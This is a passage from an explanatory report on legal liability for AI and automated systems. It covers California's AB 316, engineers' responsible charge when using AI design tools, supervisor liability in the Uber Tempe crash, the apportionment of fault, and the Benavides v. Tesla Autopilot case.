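How much this changes is debatable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the argument. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

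The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as banning any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records amendments made that September to address this concern. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

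So if the landing case came to court in California, AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing that the model chose the taxiway by itself. The developer could still argue that no careful developer would have foreseen the choice, or that the pilot had six seconds to correct it. Judges will have to distinguish these permitted arguments from the forbidden one, which could be difficult because a developer might support both with the same logs. The claimant would still have to prove every element of the case, and AB 316 doesn't determine how liability is divided among the developer, the manufacturer and the airline.

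### The engineer's seal

When AI designs an object, someone can usually check the design before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, the law generally requires a state-licensed professional engineer to do this for bridges, buildings and water systems, and the plans normally need that engineer's seal. By sealing them, the engineer vouches that they were in responsible charge, meaning that they personally directed and controlled the work.

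AI can't give that assurance, because it isn't a person. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, conclude that the firm whose engineer signed must remain responsible for errors in the sealed documents, however much of the work software did. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) takes the same position in *Policy Statement 573* (2024), stating that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. ASCE (2025) also warns that over-reliance on AI can tempt engineers into work beyond their competence, and treats the issue as a matter of ethics as well as good business.

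NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, gives more detailed guidance in its Position Statement 6.10, adopted in 2025. Under it, engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must independently check AI outputs before using them. The results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data and assumptions behind them. The statement isn't law by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed it on to the state's engineers in a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which said that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

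The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025. Under the guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must control the work directly, oversee all the data that goes in, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer should also review work in progress, not just the final product, and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors is less strict, and treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban.

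### An ethics case about a report and some drawings

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers publishes opinions on hypothetical cases. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, its opinion on case 24-02, shows what responsible charge might require of an engineer who uses AI, but does not address legal questions.

A client hires Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a newly recognised contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The report includes an analysis of groundwater data from the site, which A has monitored for over a year. A is technically strong but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts has just retired. So A uses AI for both jobs. The drafting tool A uses for the plans is new to the market, and A has never tried it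 before.

For the report, A enters the client's information, refines the result with a few prompts, and checks it thoroughly. A compares key facts with journal articles, searches for copied phrases, adjusts some wording, and sends the report to the client, sealed but marked as a draft. A gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few changes to suit the site. A doesn't mention the AI in either document. The client finds that the report reads as if two people wrote it, but is otherwise satisfied. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

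The board decided that the report had stayed under A's direction and control, because A had checked it much as one would check an intern's draft. It still called the work partly unethical, since A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out necessary technical citations. (The board regarded the upload as tantamount to publication because the software was open-source. That is doubtful as a general rule, as a firm can run open-source software on its own computers.)

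The board saw nothing wrong in itself with using the tool for the plans, but A was wrong to seal them without having been in responsible charge of them. Under NSPE's definition, an engineer in responsible charge is actively engaged from conception to completion, and the engineer or people the engineer supervises make the engineering decisions. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in their development, does not qualify.

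The case is a poor test of that rule because A's review was careless as well as late. A was about equally involved in producing the report and the plans, but checked the report more carefully. If A had verified every dimension and regulation in the plans, the board's treatment of the report suggests it would have been satisfied, but its definition suggests it might not have been. The board's comparison with an intern offers a way to reconcile the two. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints beforehand, then challenge and understand the output before accepting it. On that view, an engineer can be involved in a design without drawing any of it.

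The board was also inconsistent about disclosure. It reasoned in its discussion that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant telling the client, but concluded that A had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it. An engineer can avoid this dispute by telling the client about the use of AI.

### A part no engineer would have drawn

A harder case is a design that the engineer has checked well but can't fully explain. Suppose five steel members of a footbridge meet at a single cast joint. The engineer gives an AI program the loads, the type of steel and the space available, and gets back a twisted, hollow shape, 40% lighter than an ordinary joint. A separate structural analysis shows it will carry every load the building code requires. But the engineer can't work out why the program put a rib in one place and a hole in another. Can the engineer be in responsible charge of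 the design?

One answer is yes, because whether the joint holds depends on its shape and its steel, not on how anyone came up with them. The engineer set the problem and did the independent checks that NCEES calls for. Kassabian and Lim recommend checking AI work much as one would check a person's, and remark that people are black boxes too. Engineers who seal a colleague's design can't retrace every hunch behind it either. Engineers have also long used topology optimisation, a conventional calculation that removes material carrying little load, and it too produces shapes nobody would have drawn.

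The other answer is no, because NSPE wants engineering decisions to come from the engineer or from people under the engineer's supervision, and here the program made hundreds of small decisions about shape. The practical worry is that a check covers only the failures the checker thought of. A human designer could explain that a rib is there to stop vibration, so the checker would know to look at vibration. An analysis of strength alone would miss metal fatigue from years of footsteps and rust from rainwater collecting in the hollow, and nobody can say whether the program accounted for either.

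The practical worry is serious, but better checks can address it. If the engineer also analyses fatigue, corrosion and casting flaws, makes sure inspectors can reach the inside, and has a sample joint loaded until it breaks, they will know more about the joint's safety than a designer's explanation could have told them. That engineer has a good claim to be in responsible charge under the NCEES statement, and probably under NSPE's definition too.

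The answer is less clear in North Carolina because it depends on what "reproducing the output" means. The engineer can recalculate the joint's strength without AI, but probably can't arrive at the same shape unless a conventional optimisation program happens to produce something close. Requiring the same shape is the stricter reading, and it is more natural because the shape is the output. An engineer there would be wise to ask the board before sealing the drawings.

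Responsible charge is a licensing rule and doesn't decide who pays if the bridge falls. Negligence also requires that the carelessness caused the harm. If the joint cracked because the foundry used bad steel, an engineer who had barely glanced at the drawings might lose their licence but owe nothing for the collapse. An engineer who had directed every step could still owe a great deal if the joint failed because they forgot about fatigue.

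### Why the signing firm is left with the loss

If a fault in the program caused the harm, the engineer's firm will want to recover its losses from the vendor, but it may not get much. Kassabian and Lim expect software companies to disclaim all liability for their products' output in click-through terms and to leave users to verify that output.

None of the guidance, ethics opinions or legal summaries discussed here cites a court decision or insurance claim over an AI-made design. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 engineering leaders, lawyers, insurers and others. It reports that a couple of them saw litigation over AI-assisted engineering "beginning to evolve", but it names no case. The closest guide is an older dispute over conventional software.

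In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court upheld a licence term that limited a software company's liability to the price of its program. A building contractor had used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. On the day of the bid, the program showed the same error message 19 times. The contractor submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then found that its bid was about $1.95 million too low. An internal memo showed that Timberline had known of a bug months earlier and thought it minor. The contractor said it had never seen the licence terms, which came with the disks, but the court held that it had accepted them by using the program.

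An engineering firm's own contract may protect it less. JD Supra reports another case from the same court, *Donatelli v D.R. Strong*, in which a couple sued an engineering firm after approval to divide their land lapsed. Their contract capped the firm's liability at $2,500 or its fees, whichever was greater. The court voted five to four to let their negligence claims go ahead despite the cap. A firm could therefore owe its client millions for a faulty design and recover only a licence fee from the vendor.

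A pedestrian hurt on the footbridge never agreed to such limits and can sue the vendor directly if local law gives them a claim. Some countries also restrict disclaimers between businesses. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires liability limits in a company's standard terms to be reasonable.

NSPE argues in a position statement that those who design or deploy AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Vendors have little reason to accept those standards voluntarily while their disclaimers remain enforceable.

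### Aviation's approach to design tools

A bracket inside an aircraft wing usually carries no engineer's seal, because most American states do not require manufacturers' in-house engineers to be licensed. Aviation authorities instead approve organisations and their designs, and must decide how to treat the tools those organisations use. One option is to require evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its job, which is called qualifying the tool.

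In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This approach covers AI tools used by approved organisations generally, not only design tools. AI that runs on board an aircraft needs separate approval. The industry standard for conventional software, DO-178C, likewise requires qualification when a tool replaces a step and nobody verifies the result.

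For the strange steel joint, this approach favours the engineer who said yes, because thorough checking can make up for not knowing how the tool reached its answer. But EASA is deciding how much evidence to require about a tool, while a licensing board decides whether a person was in control, so an engineer could satisfy one and not the other.

How much a check reduces the risk depends heavily on whether it is independent of the design tool. Suppose an AI tool makes a dangerous mistake in one part out of every 1,000, and a check catches 99% of those mistakes. One bad part in 100,000 gets through. Now suppose the checking program shares a wrong assumption with the design tool, for instance about how the metal ages, and so misses half of the mistakes. About one part in 2,000 gets through, fifty times as many, even if the check still catches 99% of the other mistakes. A second AI model trained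 on the same data might well share the first one's wrong assumptions.

### Liability for not using AI

Avoiding AI altogether because of these rules could also become negligent. The Taskforce thinks a professional could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Mills & Reeve repeat its examples, such as a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours, or an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a very large volume of similar transactions. According to Legal Futures, the test is what a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have done, judged by professional guidance and expert evidence.

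This applies the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* to AI instead of radios. A precaution that is cheap, available and effective can become compulsory before most of a profession has adopted it. Kassabian and Lim draw a comparison with self-driving cars, where some argue that people must use a technology once it is demonstrably better than most humans, even if it is imperfect.

For structural engineers, the pressure to use AI will probably be strongest in checking. A person can't realistically read gigabytes of analysis results, and people get tired. A program that flags suspicious connections adds a safeguard without taking any decision away from the engineer, who can check each flagged connection. That fits even North Carolina's guidelines, because the engineer can confirm any problem without the AI. It is much harder to argue that an engineer was careless for not letting AI draw the connections,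 at least while ordinary connections are safe.

The ACEC Research Institute expects that lawyers may start asking firms why they did or didn't use AI to review a design. Courts should judge the answer by what was reasonable when the engineer signed the design, but a bridge signed off in 2026 might fail in 2040, when AI reviews may be routine and cost almost nothing. An engineer who decides against an AI review would be wise to record why.

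## Liability of the person who supervises an automated system

Someone who supervises an AI-operated system has to check it while it works, sometimes within seconds, whereas an engineer who checks an AI-made steel joint can take a week. Manufacturers and regulators rely heavily on such supervision, known as keeping a human in the loop. It affects liability as well as safety, because every other party can blame the supervisor for not stepping in.

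### What control requires

Courts and legislatures tie liability to control because a duty to prevent harm is useful only if it falls on somebody who can prevent it. It also seems unfair to blame people for events they couldn't have changed. The US federal aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. The rule has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying.

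In practice, a supervisor has control only if they have enough information to see that something is wrong, enough time to act, the authority to overrule the system, and the skill to do the job by hand. The pilot in the landing accident may have been short of all four. If the displays showed a normal approach, the only warning was the view through the window. Six seconds before touchdown, an airliner is about 70 feet above the ground. The pilot could disconnect the autopilot at any moment, but the airline had taught its crews to leave the system engaged in poor visibility. A pilot who lets the system land every night also gets little practice at landing by hand.

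### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a "moral crumple zone" as a human operator who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest the failure similarly protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, involved conventional automation. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The automatic systems shut the reactor down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the coolant level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and turned off the emergency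 pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to an explanation that ends with them. Engineers had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish sees the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France 447, where the autopilot disconnected as designed and attention turned to the pilots.

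Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give six patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians also escaped blame because the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

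Elish's article is about how the press and the public assign blame, which can differ from legal liability. An airline gains little in a civil case by blaming a pilot, because it is vicariously liable for its pilots. A carmaker gains more by blaming a customer who was supervising the system at the wheel, because the customer is not its employee, but a jury may still divide the fault, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Criminal law offers supervisors less protection, because a company does not automatically share an employee's guilt for a serious offence.

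Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think organisations are repeating the pattern with newer AI. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends medicines a patient should not take. The hospital has made a nurse the human in the loop, so the nurse gets the blame for missing the error. Whether that is fair depends on what the nurse could have known and how long they had to check.

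### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. This table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

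| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around it |
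| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alarm and a plan to slow down gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers for this and they met such pedestrians routinely.

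Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, leaving the driver to handle the emergency. At 40 mph, a car travels about 12 feet in 0.2 seconds.

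Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked, but a British test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow considerably. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and was running both systems together.

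### What Vasquez and Uber did

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and up 1 second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react to prevent the crash.

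Vasquez's lawyers disputed what she was looking at. In their letter to prosecutors, *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) said she was only listening to the show, on a personal phone that lay on the passenger seat. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a stream of messages. But Vasquez had told investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she was using the car's tablet. The tablet recorded no touches at the time. No trial tested these accounts. She was looking away from the road in all of them, but if her lawyers were right, she was doing so to follow her employer's messages.

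Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet made note-taking easier. The change let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan.

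Uber filmed its drivers, so it could have known that they were not watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless somebody had reported a driver. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Vasquez had driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her video before the crash.

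The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light regulation of testing. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, and by law it doesn't decide who is liable for them.

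### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, so no civil court decided what Uber owed. The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before and passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She also asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

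The case went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. The county attorney, Allister Adel, said that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility "to control and operate that vehicle safely" (KGUN 9, 2020).

Polk's decision not to prosecute Uber has some plausible explanations. Vasquez's lapse was on video, lasted a few seconds and broke a clear rule, while Uber's failings came from decisions that many people made over several months, each for a technical or commercial reason. Arizona law generally makes a company guilty of a serious offence only if its directors or senior managers took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. A prosecutor would have needed to identify those people and show what they knew about the danger.

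Negligent homicide requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison, in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, argued that the grand jury should have compared Vasquez with another person monitoring an automated car, rather than with the driver of an ordinary one. This is a good legal point, because monitoring is a different job from driving and in some ways harder. It helps Vasquez less if she was watching television, because a reasonable monitor's attention might drift after 19 uneventful minutes, but she would not start a show before setting off.

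Newsday (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty before trial to endangerment, a lesser charge, on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Morrison replied that with one person in the car, a crash "was not a question of if but when".

Elish's idea of a person blamed for something beyond her control fits the outcome of the Uber case better than it fits Vasquez herself. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a clear view, working brakes, full authority to use them and at least 2 seconds to act. But only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, although Uber had designed a job that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have helped and seldom checked the results. The blame she absorbed protected Uber from prosecution but not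 from paying the family's claim.

### How well people supervise machines

Experiments can partly establish what a reasonable monitor would do. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the automation's reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it rose and fell every ten minutes. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them.

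These results suggest that Uber's decision to combine two jobs was riskier than it looked, and that people stop checking an automated system when it performs steadily, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. As a system improves, its supervisor gets less practice at catching errors. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, a full-time supervisor has to step in about twice a year. If engineers make it a hundred times safer, the supervisor may wait fifty years for the first mistake and still have to catch it within seconds.

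Habits of inattention also form quickly outside the laboratory. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver-assistance features for about a month. Drivers whose car could keep itself centred in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning.

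Watching the road is not always enough to prevent a crash either. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published test-track experiments in which people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The car ahead then swerved to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not react. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still drove into the object while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

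Taking back control also takes time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds, or 6 seconds if they had been reading. People react faster when they are in danger. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.7 seconds. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact is therefore too late for a driver to take back control.

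The volunteers in all of these studies knew they were being observed, and most had less training than Vasquez, so the percentages may not apply to professionals. Takeover times are also a poor guide to her case, because she was already supposed to be watching.

If a quarter of careful people would miss a hazard, a supervisor who misses it has not clearly fallen below the standard of a reasonable person. But the company that relied on the supervisor could have foreseen that the hazard might be missed, so it is more likely to be negligent if it had no other safeguard.

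### Rules on human oversight

EASA sorts AI into four levels according to what it leaves to people. The examples here apply them to landing.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct link to a decision | Sorts past landing data for analysts |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand or decide | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Guides the autopilot while the pilot watches |
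| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft with nobody watching |

Supervisor liability is most troublesome at level 2, because at level 1 the pilot still makes the decisions, and at level 3 nobody expects a person to catch a mistake in time. A manufacturer has a reason to call its product level 2, because someone else is then liable for errors, even if no human could realistically correct them.

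EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the person to have a clear and workable role, suitable training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. It also suggests that authorities check whether a person could realistically perform the role, both in normal operation and when things go wrong. The landing-guidance system might fail that check if it gives no warning and leaves the pilot six seconds to respond.

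The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risk, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). These people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). Neither article lists enough time to act among its requirements, although oversight can hardly be effective without it.

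These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as controlling the electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The Act mostly leaves aircraft and cars to their own regulators, who have to take its requirements into account when they write new rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025. Once an oversight rule is binding, it could help injured people as well as regulators. If a manufacturer broke the rule by leaving the supervisor no workable way to intervene, its product could be presumed defective under the EU's new product liability directive.

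### When it is fair to hold the supervisor liable

There is a good case for supervisor liability. People who may lose their licence or go to prison have a reason to stay alert, and if only companies were liable, a safety driver might feel free to watch television. Some supervisors are also plainly careless. It would be odd to excuse a safety driver, whose whole job was to watch the road, for conduct that would be negligent in any other driver.

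The threat of punishment can change only behavior that people can choose. It may persuade a driver to put away a phone, but nobody can decide to stay fully alert for hours while nothing happens. The threat is also weaker when people are unlikely to be caught. Uber's written policy was to dismiss drivers who used phones, but it seldom checked, and it kept half of the drivers it caught. After the crash, it installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor within seconds when the driver looks away. The cameras probably improved drivers' attention more than a prosecution two years later could.

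Suppose the steelworks with the AI-operated crane employs one person to watch it, and that person has a stop button and gets a ten-second warning before each lift. The supervisor goes outside to take a personal call, and the crane drops its load on a worker. Holding the supervisor liable is fair, because they had the information, time, authority and skill to stop the lift and chose to leave. The company would usually have to pay the injured worker as well, because it employs the supervisor.

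Suppose the company gives one supervisor twelve cranes to watch on a single screen. Warnings last one second, and managers complain whenever someone stops a lift without good reason. If a load falls while the supervisor is looking at another crane, the fault lies with whoever designed the job. Punishing the supervisor would be unfair and would not prevent the next accident, because any replacement would fail in the same way.

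Many real cases fall between these two, with a supervisor whose attention drifted in a job that makes this likely. Britain has chosen to protect people in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an approved self-driving car drives itself. Where the law still relies on a supervisor, the company could put trained supervisors in a simulator before anyone gets hurt, make the system fail without warning, and count how many step in. If a quarter of them did not, the company would know that its safeguard fails a quarter of the time, and would find it hard to argue after a real accident that only the supervisor was at fault.

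## Dividing liability among several parties

When the supervisor isn't the only one at fault, a court has to divide the loss. This is difficult when many people each contributed a little and no single contribution seems decisive. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, writing about government, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

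The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Teams write software in pieces, often reusing code from elsewhere, and other companies then build it into machines. One of her examples was the Therac-25, whose overdoses stemmed from coding errors, weak testing and a design that left out the mechanical safety locks of earlier models. Similarly, in Uber's test programme, one decision delayed the car's braking by a second and another removed one of the two people from the car. The people behind each decision could assume that something else would prevent a crash.

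Several parties can each meet the but-for test of causation for the same harm, so courts don't need to find a decisive contributor. Usually nobody can tell which defendant caused which injury, so the court divides the damages by percentages of fault.

### A loss of 10 million

Suppose an AI-operated baggage tractor at an airport injures a visiting electrician, whose losses come to 10 million. A court puts 20% of the fault on the manufacturer for a badly placed sensor, 50% on the operator for ignoring earlier near misses, 25% on the supervisor for looking away, and 5% on the electrician for stepping outside the marked path.

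Comparative fault reduces a victim's claim only by the victim's own share of the fault, so the electrician can recover 9.5 million. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, which for the manufacturer is 2 million. Under joint and several liability, the electrician can collect the whole 9.5 million from the manufacturer, which can then recover 5 million from the operator and 2.5 million from the supervisor. If everyone can pay, the manufacturer ends up paying 2 million under either rule.

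They lead to different results if the operator goes bankrupt and pays nothing. The table shows who then bears the loss, in millions, if the supervisor can still pay. In the last column, the court divides the operator's unpaid share among everyone else, including the victim, in proportion to their fault.

| Who bears the loss | Several | Joint and several | Missing share divided |
|---|---|---|---|
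| Manufacturer (20%) | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Supervisor (25%) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Electrician (5%) | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Few supervisors have 2.5 million. If this supervisor has no money, the electrician collects 2 million under several liability, while under joint and several liability the manufacturer pays 9.5 million and recovers none of it.

Supporters of joint and several liability argue that if one responsible party goes bankrupt, it is fairer for the loss to fall on another party that helped cause the injury than on the injured person. Critics object that a company 1% at fault may have to pay nearly all the damages because it is the only one with money. Manufacturers face the greatest risk of this when they sell AI systems to small operators with little insurance.

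Many American states compromise by using thresholds. Some bar victims from any compensation once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, and a few still bar a victim who is even slightly at fault, which would leave the electrician with nothing. Others impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with a large enough share. In a state with a 51% threshold, the operator of the baggage tractor would avoid joint and several liability at 50%, unless the court added the share of the supervisor it employs. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury had put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares to get 64%, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold.

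When several companies are liable for the same damage under the EU's new product liability directive, they are jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer also can't pay less because somebody else, such as a careless driver, contributed to the accident. Florida mostly uses several liability, which made a large difference in the best-known case about a driver-assistance system.

### Benavides v. Tesla

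On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a poorly lit, undivided two-lane road. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. It limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go at 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

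The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts before trial in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning and did not brake. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

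Autopilot relies on machine learning to interpret camera images, but the plaintiffs mostly attacked ordinary design choices. They said Tesla should have:

- stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for;
- watched drivers with a camera, when the car only checked for hands on the wheel;
- made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.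 He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone in its post-trial motion, arguing that he had ignored repeated warnings, knew that watching for stop signs was his job, and was overriding the cruise control with his foot. Tesla added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe even in a car without Autopilot.

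Tesla's point about 2019 technology is strong against the braking theory but weaker against the first theory, because a car that limits its speed by road type could presumably have refused to switch on Autopilot there. The concession about an ordinary car weakens the first theory, though, since the jury had to believe that McGee would have behaved differently without Autopilot. The plaintiffs answered that he reached for the phone because he trusted the car. One of their experts said so, although McGee had not.

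### The missing crash data

After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles its Autopilot data into a package and sends it to the company, which can use the data to reconstruct what the car detected and did. In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the data from McGee's car. Tesla handed over video and some logs but said it could not find the package, and concluded that the car had never sent it.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Their experts recovered the full data package and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The judge wrote in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had possessed the data "all along".

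The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the data and of persuading a police investigator not to ask for it. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. According to The Spokesman-Review, its lawyer said in an interview that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. The plaintiffs asked the judge to decide the case in their favor, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She granted their motion only in part, and the question of defect went to trial.

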